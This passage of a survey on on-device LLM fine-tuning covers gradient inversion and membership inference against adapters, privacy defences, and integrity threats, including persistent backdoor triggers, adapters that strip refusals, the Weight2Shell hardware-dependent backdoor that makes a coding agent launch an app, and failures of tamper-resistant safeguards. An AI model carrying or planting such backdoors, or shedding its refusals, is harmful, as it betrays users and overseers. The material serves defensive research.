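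Mixing several inputs gives some protection. Training adds up the gradients of all the records in a batch, the group that the phone processes together. For N tokens, the gradient for A is

(Bᵀg₁)x₁ᵀ + … + (Bᵀg_N)x_Nᵀ

This has only r rows, each a different mixture of the N inputs. If N is no larger than r, an attacker can test every token in the vocabulary by checking whether some combination of the rows gives its embedding. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) reports that a 2024 attack called DAGER works this way. Against a rank-8 adapter, DAGER would need batches of no more than eight tokens.

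### Rebuilding text from adapter updates

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, rebuilt much larger batches, but from a different kind of adapter. A bottleneck adapter squeezes a layer's output into a shorter list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function and expands the list again. It has biases, so the division above works. The server follows the training protocol, knows the frozen model and sees one phone's gradients. The attack has four steps:

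1. Divide each neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient to get mixtures of the private inputs.
2. Test every token in the vocabulary against these mixtures, which gives an unordered set of words.
3. Build sentences from the words, discard the ungrammatical ones, and run the rest through the frozen model.
4. Keep the sentences whose internal values fit the gradients of an adapter deeper in the model.

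With batches of up to eight sentences, the attack recovered nearly all the words and word pairs from BERT, GPT2-Large and Qwen2.5-7B. It still recovered everything from Qwen with batches of 128. Recovery from GPT2-Large fell from about 100 per cent at 32 sentences to zero at 64 on two of the three datasets.

Chen, Luo and colleagues prove that the attack cannot recover more distinct tokens than the bottleneck has neurons, which may explain this sudden failure. They made the bottleneck half as wide as the model, which gives 640 neurons for GPT2-Large and 1,792 for Qwen. By comparison, a typical LoRA adapter has a rank of 8 or 16, and they state that the attack would not directly apply to kinds of adapter other than the one they attacked.

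Sami and colleagues' attack on LoRA relies on a dishonest server that sends the phones a sabotaged base model and adapter. The model marks each position in the text with very large numbers and passes the tokens through most of its layers unchanged. The adapter's starting values then make each column of the gradient of its B matrix reveal the token at one position. A rank-4 adapter reveals four tokens per layer, so four layers are enough for a 16-token text.

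The table shows how much they recovered from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on five datasets of short texts.

| Texts in the batch | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| 8 | 97.8–99.8% |
| 16 | 85.8–91.1% |
| 32 | 60.2–66.3% |
| 64 | 41.6–52.2% |

The sabotaged model is useless for its real task, but Sami and colleagues argue that this wouldn't protect the user, because the attack takes one round and phones usually train unattended while charging. Accepting only base models signed by a trusted vendor could protect a phone, unless the same vendor ran the training server.

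### Tiny batches and dishonest servers

Critics object that many attacks assume conditions real systems rarely meet. *ARES* (2026), which itself proposes an attack, notes that attacks by honest servers usually work only on batches smaller than 64, and that dishonest servers typically have to alter the model's architecture.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, make the most detailed case. They tested the usual attack on images, in which an honest but curious server starts with random noise and adjusts it until its gradient matches that of the private image. They gave the attacker a batch of one image and its correct label. Of five modern image classifiers, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable picture. Three object detectors leaked nothing when trained normally.

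Overestimating the risk is harmful too. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers trained a shared model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The privacy regulator concluded that the model's weights might expose patients' data, and the project ended without an extension.

But their results cover only images, and only attacks that search for a matching gradient. Attacks that calculate the input directly, as in the example with (3, 1, 2), can recover much more. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, with a server that only observed an honestly trained network. So neither a large batch nor an honest server guarantees safety. Their attack needs the gradient from a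 single training step, whereas phones in federated learning often train for many steps and send only the total change.

A batch of one is also realistic on a phone, where memory limits how many texts the software can process at once. But one text may contain hundreds of tokens, and LoRA mixes them into a few rows. None of these papers shows an honest server recovering long texts from a low-rank LoRA adapter.

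*CENSOR* (2025) proposes a defence and tests it with a batch size of one because that favours the attacker most. This is a good test because a defence should hold in the worst case, but it provides little evidence of how often attacks would succeed in practice.

### Membership inference on finished adapters

An attacker who can't rebuild a record may still be able to tell whether it was in the training data. For example, if a clinic trained an adapter on its cancer patients' notes, showing that someone's notes were in the training data would reveal their cancer diagnosis.

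Models usually assign higher probabilities to text they trained on, but they also do this for any simple or common text. Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, correct for this with the public base model:

membership score = error of the base model − error of the adapted model

A high score means that fine-tuning made the text much easier to predict. The attack's success was measured by AUC, the probability that a random member of the training set scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

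For LoRA adapters on Llama-2 7B, the best attack had an AUC of 0.765 on news articles, 0.721 on chatbot conversations and 0.775 on medical exam questions. Without the base model for comparison, the best AUC on the medical questions was 0.689. These adapters were trained for three passes over 8,000 to 10,000 records. After ten passes, the best AUC approached 1. A personal adapter might be more exposed, because it learns from far fewer records and may need more passes.

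Two simple changes to training reduced the risk. Each of Llama's blocks contains two matrices, called up and gate, that widen the list of numbers passing through. When Ran and colleagues left these out of the adapter, the best AUC on news articles fell from 0.765 to 0.620. Performance hardly changed on news and conversations but fell moderately on the medical questions. The other change was dropout, which switches off random parts of the adapter at each step. At a rate of 95 per cent, it lowered the AUC by up to 0.154 with little effect on performance.

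Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, improved on attacks that average the error over a whole text. A few specialist words can dominate that average, because fine-tuning makes them easier to predict in every text on the subject, whether or not the model trained on that text. Their attack slides short windows along the text, compares the two models' errors in each window, and counts how many windows suggest membership. Across 11 datasets, its average AUC was 0.839, against 0.754 for the best older attack.

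### Keeping gradients in protected hardware

GradSec protects gradients from malware on the phone. Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues (2022), in *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone*, point out that malware can find a layer's gradient in two ways. It can follow the backward pass, or it can compare the weights before and after a training step:

gradient = (old weights − new weights) / learning rate

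GradSec keeps a protected layer's weights, inputs, outputs and error signals inside the TEE. Because TrustZone has little memory, GradSec protects only a few layers at a time. It can protect the same layers throughout training or change them between rounds so that an attacker never collects a complete history of any layer.

| Attack on a small image classifier | Layers in the TEE | AUC before | AUC after | Extra training time |
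|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The last | 0.95 | 0.85 | 212% |
| Guessing a property of the people in the data, such as gender | Two at a time, changing | 0.99 | 0.78 | 58% |

The attacks became weaker but still worked. To test GradSec, Ait Messaoud and colleagues simulated the TEE by deleting the protected layers' gradients from the attacker's data. The gradient formula suggests that an attacker could get around this, because the gradient of the layer after a protected one can reveal the protected layer's output.

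Protecting selected layers would do even less for a language model whose base model runs on an ordinary GPU, because malware could read the text's activations there without gradients. If the messages are in normal storage, the malware could read them directly. Only keeping the whole process in protected hardware would hide the messages from a compromised operating system.

### Showing the server only a sum

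Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of many phones' updates without learning any individual update. In the usual method, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose phones A, B and C have the updates 5, 2 and 7, and the shared numbers are 40 for A and B, 13 for A and C, and 28 for B and C. If the first-named phone in each pair adds the number, the phones send 58, −10 and −34, which sum to 14, the same total as the original updates.

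| Phone | Calculation | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 + 40 + 13 | 58 |
| Second | 2 − 40 + 28 | −10 |
| Third | 7 − 13 − 28 | −34 |
| Total | 5 + 2 + 7 | 14 |

The shared numbers cancel in the total. Real systems do this for every parameter, using modular arithmetic so that each message looks random, and they can recover if a phone drops out.

The sum of the phones' updates can still leak private data. If each phone sends the gradient from a single step, the sum is the gradient of one large batch, so attacks that work on large batches also threaten secure aggregation. A dishonest server could also send a working model to one phone and a model that produces only zero gradients to the others. The sum would then be that phone's update. To prevent this, phones need to check that they have all received the same model.

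With LoRA, the server needs the average of the products BA, but secure aggregation gives it only the separate averages of B and A. Suppose B and A are both 1 on one phone and both −1 on another. Both products are 1, but the averages of B and A are both 0, so the combined adapter does nothing. The phones can avoid this by sharing a fixed A and training only B.

Hiding individual updates also makes it harder for the server to spot poisoned ones.

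### Training on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) uses it to let a weak device use a server's computing power. The device keeps the private text and the adapter. At each layer, it encrypts the input x, the server multiplies it by the base weights W, and the device decrypts Wx and adds the adapter's output, BAx. This hides both the text and the adapter from the server. The device's owner could work out W from x and Wx, so the method only suits public base models.

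It is also slow. One training step of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 16 tokens took 57 minutes and 38 seconds on a laptop GPU. At that rate, a 512-token text would take about 31 hours. Many servers could share the work, but a recent phone can train a larger model by itself.

Encryption adds less overhead if the phones train locally and encrypt only their updates. *SHE-LoRA* (2025) reduces the overhead further by encrypting only the parameters that it ranks as most important. The safety of this approach depends on what remains unencrypted. When a phone trains on a single token, one complete unencrypted row of A's gradient would be enough to identify the token.

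### Limiting what the result can reveal

TEEs, secure aggregation and encryption hide the calculation, but the finished adapter may still have memorised private records. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the result. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of possible results O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

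If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, adding or removing a record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10 per cent. The limit rises to a factor of about 2.7 if ε is 1, and about 22,000 if ε is 10. A small positive δ allows the limit to fail in rare cases.

Developers usually achieve this by clipping and adding noise:

1. Calculate a separate gradient v for each record.
2. If v is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
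3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add random noise in proportion to C.

Clipping ensures that no record can change the sum by more than C, and the noise hides changes of that size.

The definition protects each record but may not protect a person who contributes many. Ran and colleagues use it this way, as does *DP-FedLoRA* (2025), a method for language models on devices, whose neighbouring datasets differ in at most one sample. For someone who contributes 405 reviews, an ε of 0.1 per record becomes 40.5 for all of them together, which is no meaningful limit. To protect the whole person, D and D′ must differ in all of that person's data, and the system must clip each phone's entire update instead of each record's gradient.

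User-level privacy works for a model that many people train together, but not for a personal adapter, because an adapter that is almost the same with or without its owner's data has learnt almost nothing about the owner. A personal adapter has to be kept secret instead.

Who adds the noise also matters. Chen, Luo and colleagues tested noise as a defence against their curious server, but in their set-up the server adds it after receiving the real gradients. That protects the training data from people who see the finished model, but not from the server. If each of n phones instead adds noise with 1/√n of the standard deviation needed in the sum, secure aggregation produces a sum with the right amount of noise, and the server never sees an update without noise.

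Differential privacy was the most effective defence that Ran and colleagues tried, but it also had the biggest drawbacks. The best AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.54, even with an ε of 10. On news articles, however, the model's error on new text rose from 1.098 to 1.223 at that setting, and to 1.969 at an ε of 0.1. Training also took 7 to 31 times as long.

### Thirty daily releases

Every update that a phone sends uses up some privacy. Suppose it sends one a day for 30 days, and each is (ε, δ)-private. Basic composition adds up the losses, giving a total of 30ε and 30δ. Advanced composition uses the fact that the losses are unlikely all to be at their worst together. For k releases, it gives a total of

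ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

in exchange for an extra failure probability δ′. With δ′ set to one in a million, the totals are:

| Daily ε | Days | Basic total | Advanced total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 365 | 36.5 | 13.9 |

Both formulas give valid upper limits, so a developer can use the smaller one. Over 30 days, advanced composition hardly helps and can be much worse. It helps more over longer periods, as long as the daily loss is small.

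If the noise follows a normal distribution, a more exact method is available. A release whose noise has standard deviation s costs

ρ = C²/(2s²)

These costs add up, and the total converts to

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With s = 20C and δ = 10⁻⁶, one release has an ε of 0.26. Thirty releases have a total ε of 1.5, whereas basic composition would give 7.9.

Google used this measure for a language model that it trained on people's phones. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) reports a ρ of 0.81 for the model, which predicts the next word for Spanish-language users of the Gboard keyboard. The formula converts this to an ε of about 9.4 if δ is 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee covers everything a user contributed to that model, not just a single sentence. If Google trained another model on the same people's typing, the privacy losses from the two models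 would add up.

A published ε can also cover only a single day. Apple reports an ε of 4 for collecting statistics on popular emoji, with one submission a day. Under basic composition, someone who submitted every day for 30 days could have a total ε of 120.

### Why average scores mislead

An AUC close to 0.5 may look like proof of privacy, but it can hide a few people who are completely exposed. Suppose a model trained on 1,000 records, and an attack identifies 20 of them with certainty but can only guess about the other 980. Its AUC is

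0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51

This is in the range that Ran and colleagues measured with differential privacy, where a mathematical limit also protects unusual records. Dropout has no such limit, so a low AUC is weaker evidence that it protects everyone.

A more informative measure is how many members an attack finds while wrongly accusing very few non-members. In the same example, an attacker who allows one false accusation per 1,000 non-members finds about 21 of the 1,000 members, compared with one by guessing.

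The attack by Chen, Du and colleagues found 14.6 per cent of members on average at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for the best older attack. The gap in AUC was much less striking.

Measuring a low false-positive rate requires a large test set. Ran and colleagues used 512 non-members, so a rate of 1 per cent corresponds to about five records, and they could not have measured a rate of 0.1 per cent.

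### Planted records and audits

Ordinary test records may also miss the worst cases, since most of them resemble many others. A tester can instead plant unusual records, often called canaries, in the training data. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini et al., 2018) introduced a well-known version of this test. The tester adds a sentence containing a random code, trains the model, and ranks all possible codes by the probability the model assigns them. If the planted code ranks first out of a million, the model has clearly memorised it, but if it ranks somewhere in the middle, the test has found no sign of memorisation.

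Planted records can also test a claimed ε. The definition of differential privacy limits every membership attack:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Rearranged, this gives the smallest ε that is consistent with an attack's results:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

If an attack on a model finds 14.6 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the model's ε must be at least 2.7, assuming δ is negligible. The older attack's 5.2 per cent would show only that ε is at least 1.6. A developer who wrongly claimed an ε of 2 would therefore pass an audit that used the older attack but fail one that used the newer attack.

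Training a model thousands of times to estimate these rates would be impractical on a phone. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes a test that needs only one training run. The tester prepares many canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, someone who hasn't seen the tosses guesses which canaries were included, and may skip any they are unsure about. If δ is zero, each guess has at most an e^ε/(1 + e^ε) chance of being right. If 95 out of 100 guesses are right, ε is probably at least 2.2, after allowing for luck.

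An audit can disprove a claimed ε but can't confirm it, because a better attack might find more leakage. It can also reveal programming mistakes that a mathematical proof would miss, such as failing to add the noise. For a system that keeps learning, the canaries need to go through the same daily updates as the user's data, and the auditor should have every update that a real attacker could collect.

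## Poisoned updates, tampered weights and lost safeguards

A phone can keep its owner's data private and still end up with a model that does the wrong thing. Someone may have planted a hidden behaviour in the model, or months of training on harmless data may have gradually removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Integrity normally means that nobody has made an unauthorised change, but on-device adaptation makes authorised changes all the time, so a bad change is much harder to notice.

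A digital signature is enough to detect tampering with a file that should never change, such as the base weights or an adapter that a vendor ships. It doesn't work for an adapter trained on the phone, because nobody has a correct copy to compare it with. Protected hardware could sign the adapter when training ends, which would reveal any later change to the file, but an adapter poisoned during training would also get a valid signature.

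For a model that keeps changing, integrity therefore has three parts:

1. The base weights match the maker's signed copy.
2. Each version of the adapter came from the previous one through an approved training procedure, using data the owner meant to include.
3. The new version still does what it should and refuses what it should.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Does a signature reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
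| Bad training data | Normal training teaches a harmful behaviour | No |
| Malicious adapter | The owner installs somebody else's harmful file | Only if the phone rejects unknown signers |
| Direct edits | An attacker rewrites stored weights | Yes |
| Lost safeguards | Normal training weakens refusals | No |

### Backdoors that survive further training

If a phone trains a model on the messages its owner receives, an outsider can add training data by writing to the owner. The best measurements of how long a planted behaviour lasts come from a different attack, in which the attacker poisons a model before releasing it.

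Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, trained small language models to classify the sentiment of short texts, but to reply "sorry, I cannot answer that" whenever a text ended with a secret trigger. They then fine-tuned the models as an unsuspecting user might, first on clean examples of the same task and then on programming and mathematics. The table shows how often the trigger worked in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

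| How the attacker made the backdoor | At release | After clean examples | After new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger of rare words | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger optimised to work at release | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Direct edit to the weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Trigger optimised to last | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Further training removed the simple backdoors but not the one designed to last. For that one, Cui and colleagues chose a trigger whose training gradient pointed in a similar direction to the clean task's gradient, so each step of clean training tended to reinforce the backdoor too.

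The 100 per cent in the last column depends on the user's training method. While training the model on the new tasks, the user also replayed old sentiment examples, a common way to stop a model from forgetting. Without replay, the trigger worked 67 per cent of the time. It still worked 100 per cent of the time when the user froze part of the model to preserve its old skills. Continual learning methods that protect useful knowledge can therefore protect a backdoor too. Cui and colleagues didn't test LoRA, which freezes all the base weights. A backdoor in those weights would stay there, although the adapter might alter its effect.

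After training on the new tasks, the model with the lasting backdoor solved 41 per cent of the mathematics problems, compared with 59 per cent for a clean model. A careful tester might notice this gap, but most users don't have a clean model for comparison, and the gap almost disappeared when the user trained on the tasks in the opposite order. A detector that examines the model's internal activity caught 99 per cent of the inputs containing the trigger, but it also flagged 10 per cent of the normal ones, which would mean about five false alarms a day on a phone that handles 50 normal requests.

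### Adapters from strangers

An adapter much smaller than its base model can remove the model's refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured this with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (specific and convincing help). A LoRA adapter trained on just 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93 and Qwen3-32B to 0.86.

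Hossain and colleagues studied people who tamper with their own copy of a model. But the training produces an ordinary adapter, which its maker could publish as a writing assistant. They also tested a version in which a trigger sets off the harmful behaviour. This version averaged 0.79 across 21 models, though they didn't try to make it hard to detect.

A phone could accept only adapters signed by a trusted store. The signature shows who approved an adapter, so its value depends on how well the store tests adapters. In November 2026, the security company CertiK showed how a model could pass such a test and still be dangerous.

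### Weight2Shell

CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers typed "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which they had connected to a Qwen model. The Calculator app opened when the model ran on a Mac, but when it ran on an Nvidia A100 GPU, Codex only replied politely. The weight files on the two machines had identical hashes, and the model contained no code to check which machine it was on.

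The difference came from how the two systems handle extremely small numbers. The weights were in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers smaller than 2⁻¹²⁶ need special treatment. CertiK doubled 4,096 numbers of size 2⁻¹³⁰ on each machine. The A100 always returned the correct answer, 2⁻¹²⁹, while the Mac always returned zero.

Many neurons in a language model have a gate, a number that multiplies the neuron's output. If a tiny gate value becomes zero, the neuron contributes nothing. CertiK trained the model to output a request for the Calculator, then trained a gate to suppress that request. The gate suppressed it on the A100 but not on the Mac. *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the same method can make a model answer requests on one machine that it refuses on another.

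A store that tested this model only on Nvidia GPUs would have approved it, and every Mac would have verified the file as genuine. But the attack needed an agent with permission to run commands, so strict permissions would have limited the damage. The demonstration also used a whole model, and an adapter would have to create the same tiny values to work the same way.

Making all chips treat tiny numbers the same way would stop this trigger but not others based on rounding. In *SoK*, Huang and colleagues describe a backdoor that is inactive at full precision and activates when a developer rounds the weights to 8 bits for a phone. A tester therefore needs to run the final, rounded file on each type of chip that will use it.

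### Edits to stored weights

An attacker who can write to a phone's storage can plant a backdoor in a model without training anything. TYPHON, the tool that makes a read-only model writable, calculates the weight changes and can leave ordinary answers intact. Huang and colleagues think the hardest part is finding the right weights to change. DeepPayload, another attack they describe, adds a trigger-detecting branch to the model without changing its weights.

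The direct edit in Cui and colleagues' experiments needed only 15 prompts, but its trigger worked 49 to 69 per cent of the time at release across three models. In the smallest model, it also cut accuracy on the sentiment task to 70 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for the other backdoors. Clean training brought accuracy back above 90 per cent, but the trigger still worked about half the time. A user who retrained the model to fix its accuracy would therefore still have a backdoored model.

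A hash check would detect any of these edits to the base weights if it runs where the attacker can't alter it. It must also cover the copy in memory, since an attacker who controls the operating system can edit the weights after the check finishes.

### Refusals lost by accident

Fine-tuning reduces a model's error on the new examples. If none of them involves refusing a request, nothing in the training preserves the model's refusals, which can weaken without anyone intending it.

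Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless data and then gave it harmful requests. Its harmfulness score averaged 0.35, compared with 0.85 after deliberate attacks. For each method, they tried 40 training settings and kept the most harmful result that didn't reduce the model's general ability by more than a tenth. The 0.35 is therefore close to the worst result from harmless training, and a typical user would probably do less damage. A phone that trains every night has many more chances to reach a bad result, but these experiments didn't measure repeated updates.

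### Versions, tests and rollback

The simplest defence against a bad update is to be able to undo it. Protected hardware can keep a signed log in which each entry contains the hash of the new adapter, the hash of the previous one, the version of the training software and the test results. Keeping old adapters takes little space. An adapter with 2.4 million parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, is about 5 MB, so a month of daily copies needs about 150 MB.

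Rolling back an adapter conflicts with the protection against replaying old ones. If the hardware accepts only the newest version, the owner can't go back, but if it accepts any signed version, an attacker can restore one with a known flaw. To resolve this, the hardware can give a restored adapter a new, higher version number once the owner approves. It must also clear the optimiser values and exclude the bad data, or the next night's training could bring the problem back.

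The phone should test each new adapter before using it, comparing it with the previous day's version and also with a fixed early version. If the phone only checks that the refusal rate is no more than one percentage point lower than the day before, the rate could fall by 30 points over 30 days without a single failed test.

A short test can miss rare failures. If a model passes all of 200 randomly chosen prompts, its true failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That limit does not apply to prompts containing a secret trigger, which random prompts almost never include. Results on one safety test also only partly predict results on others. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, changes in StrongREJECT scores correlated at 0.54 to 0.71 with changes in three other measures of harmful behaviour.

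### Averaging updates from many phones

In federated learning, one corrupted phone can damage the model that all the phones share. For example, if four uncorrupted phones send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for the same parameter and a corrupted fifth sends 50, the average rises from 1.0 to 10.8.

| How the server combines them | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 10.8 |
| Average after limiting each value to 2 | 1.2 |
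| Median | 1.0 |

Limiting values and taking the median are both forms of robust averaging. They stop crude attacks, but an attacker who always sends 1.1 looks like an honest phone and can push the model slightly in every round. The median can also ignore honest minorities. If a tenth of users write in another language, their updates may look like outliers and have no effect.

Two LoRA adapters can behave identically even if the B and A matrices in one are the negatives of those in the other, so a server that compares B and A separately may treat an honest phone as an outlier. Sharing a fixed A, as some systems might already do for secure aggregation, also avoids this problem.

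Robust averaging also conflicts with secure aggregation, because the server can't take a median of individual updates that are hidden from it. Phones could limit their own updates before masking them, but a corrupted phone would skip this step unless protected hardware enforced it. An owner who trains a personal adapter alone has no updates from other phones to compare against.

### Checking the training itself

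*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTune, a way to check that training followed an agreed procedure. They designed it for companies that pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a secret model. The client never sees the weights, and the provider might skip steps to save money, use a cheaper model or plant a backdoor.

AFTune works as follows:

1. Before any contract, the provider publishes a hash of the base model. The client hashes its own training data, and the two agree on the settings.
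2. They divide the training into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. One block might cover layers 5 to 8 during steps 17 to 24.
3. The provider trains on ordinary GPUs. At the edges of each block, it saves the activations, gradients, weights and optimiser values, and sends their hashes to the client. These hashes are commitments, because the provider can't change the saved values later without a mismatch.
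4. Once the provider has sent all the hashes, the client chooses some blocks at random.
5. A TEE on the provider's side loads each chosen block and checks the saved values against their hashes. It then repeats the calculation and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences.
6. The TEE tells the client only whether the block passed, so the weights stay secret.

Each block starts from values its neighbours produced. The chain leads back to the published base model and the client's own data, so the provider can't invent a consistent history from a different starting point.

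If the provider has tampered with k blocks and the client checks a fraction π of them all, the chance of detection is about

1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

If 100 of 1,000 blocks have been altered, checking 1 per cent of all the blocks gives a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one altered block. Cheating that affects fewer blocks is harder to detect. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with 2,048 training examples and blocks of four layers by eight steps.

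| What the provider does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Poisons a tenth of the data | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poisons a tenth of the data | 10%, all where data enters the model | 97.8% |
| Changes a tenth of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

The third row looks surprisingly good because data enters at only 16 blocks in this short run, and a tenth of all the blocks is enough to cover most of those 16.

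With LoRA, AFTune made training 13 to 17 per cent slower. Storage was a much larger burden, at 115 to 152 GB for 2,048 examples. LoRA shrinks the trained weights but not the activations and gradients, which make up most of the record AFTune stores.

### When the trainer is a phone

AFTune assumes that the client owns the data and distrusts the provider who runs the training. In on-device adaptation, the phone's owner supplies the data and controls the training, and the model's maker, or whoever runs the server that combines updates, wants to check that training.

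The maker then still knows the hash of the base model but has no trusted hash of the data. An owner who runs the training correctly on harmful text would pass every check, because AFTune verifies only the training calculation. So would an innocent owner whose messages contain poisoned text.

The saved records are also more dangerous on a phone. Activations and gradients can reveal private text, so the owner wouldn't want the maker to have them. If the base weights are secret, the maker wouldn't want the owner to have them either, because the inputs and outputs of each block would help the owner copy the hidden layers. Encrypting the records would protect both sides, but they would still take up storage. At the rate Jin and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B, the 405 reviews that Geyko and colleagues used on an iPhone would produce about 23 GB, though a smaller model would produce less.

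Phone owners are also harder to deter than providers. Jin and colleagues argue that a provider caught once loses its clients' trust for good. A phone owner who is caught can reset the device or buy another.

AFTune's approach suits a phone better when the owner is the one who needs protection. The phone's TEE could commit to each training step and recheck a few later to find out whether malware had altered the adapter. No one else would need proof, so the TEE could delete the records after each check. Nobody has yet shown that this would fit within a phone's memory and battery limits.

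### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Every defence so far lets a determined owner train the model on harmful data, so some researchers have tried to build refusals that fine-tuning can't remove.

Two methods from 2024 seemed promising. *Representation Noising* (2024), or RepNoise, pushes a model's internal response to harmful questions towards random noise, leaving little information for later training to use. The protected model reportedly still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model to withstand them. They tested it against up to 26 attacks and reported that it resisted hundreds of training steps.

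Both claims proved fragile within months. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the RepNoise test with the original model, code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples. They ran the attack with five random seeds, and the defence failed in some runs. TAR could also fail when the seed changed, and small changes to the training software, its settings or the wording of the test prompts altered the results.

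Newer defences have done little better. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, five of them with added defences, and successfully attacked every one. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model scored only about 18 per cent on a general knowledge test with TAR, compared with 45 per cent without it. Of the seven defences the researchers built themselves, four made almost no difference to Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B under deliberate attack.

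*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) explains why these methods tend to fail. It reviews 15 defences and finds two strategies: some try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and others let it learn but try to ruin its general ability as it does. All of them are designed for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a few simulated training steps. The maker has to choose that limit before releasing the model, and the attacker can then train for longer.

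The tests covered six defences, four models and three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. Every model ended more harmful than it started, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. At the highest learning rate, the six protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B finished within 0.013 of the unprotected one. However, one defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout on one model, and in several runs the attacker could get harmful answers only by reducing the model's general ability.

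*Representation Noising* and its successors defend mainly against fine-tuning, but some attacks need no training. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that two methods needing little compute raised attack success from under 10 per cent to between 16 and 97 per cent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that, because such attacks exist, resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test for a model people run themselves.

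*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Hossain and colleagues tested refusals, not missing knowledge, so their results don't cover this method. Its protection may last longer because an attacker has to teach the model something new, but an owner who has the missing material can still do that. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the paper's test of 10,000 fine-tuning steps cost only about $200. Its author knew of no rigorous study of how the cost grows with model size.

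### What a maker can claim

Qi and colleagues recommend narrow claims, like the ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Similarly, a model's maker could state how often it still refused harmful requests after a given number of training steps on named datasets, across several random seeds.

Such a claim is most useful when the damage is accidental. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data, which is closer to what an ordinary owner might do by accident. After they tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither model resisted a full-strength attack. A maker could honestly say that such a defence reduces accidental damage to a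 particular model, but not that it stops an owner who wants to remove the refusals.

The maker could claim more if the weights and the training stayed inside protected hardware. The hardware could then limit the number of training steps, mix examples of refusals into the owner's data, and reject any adapter that failed a safety test. Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service can already do all this, because they control the training. On a phone, the claim would hold only while the hardware kept the weights hidden, because an owner who extracted them could train without these limits. None of the phone prototypes described earlier supports training.

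## What makes a test attack realistic and adaptive

Several defences for on-device models passed their designers' tests but then failed tests run by others. ArrowCloak, for example, resisted the attack it was built to stop but not a later one. Test results depend heavily on the attacker the tester chooses, and researchers disagree about how much that attacker should know and be able to do.

### Only the key is secret

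In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The reason is that everyone who uses a cipher shares its design, which can take years to replace, whereas a key is a random value that its owner can change quickly.

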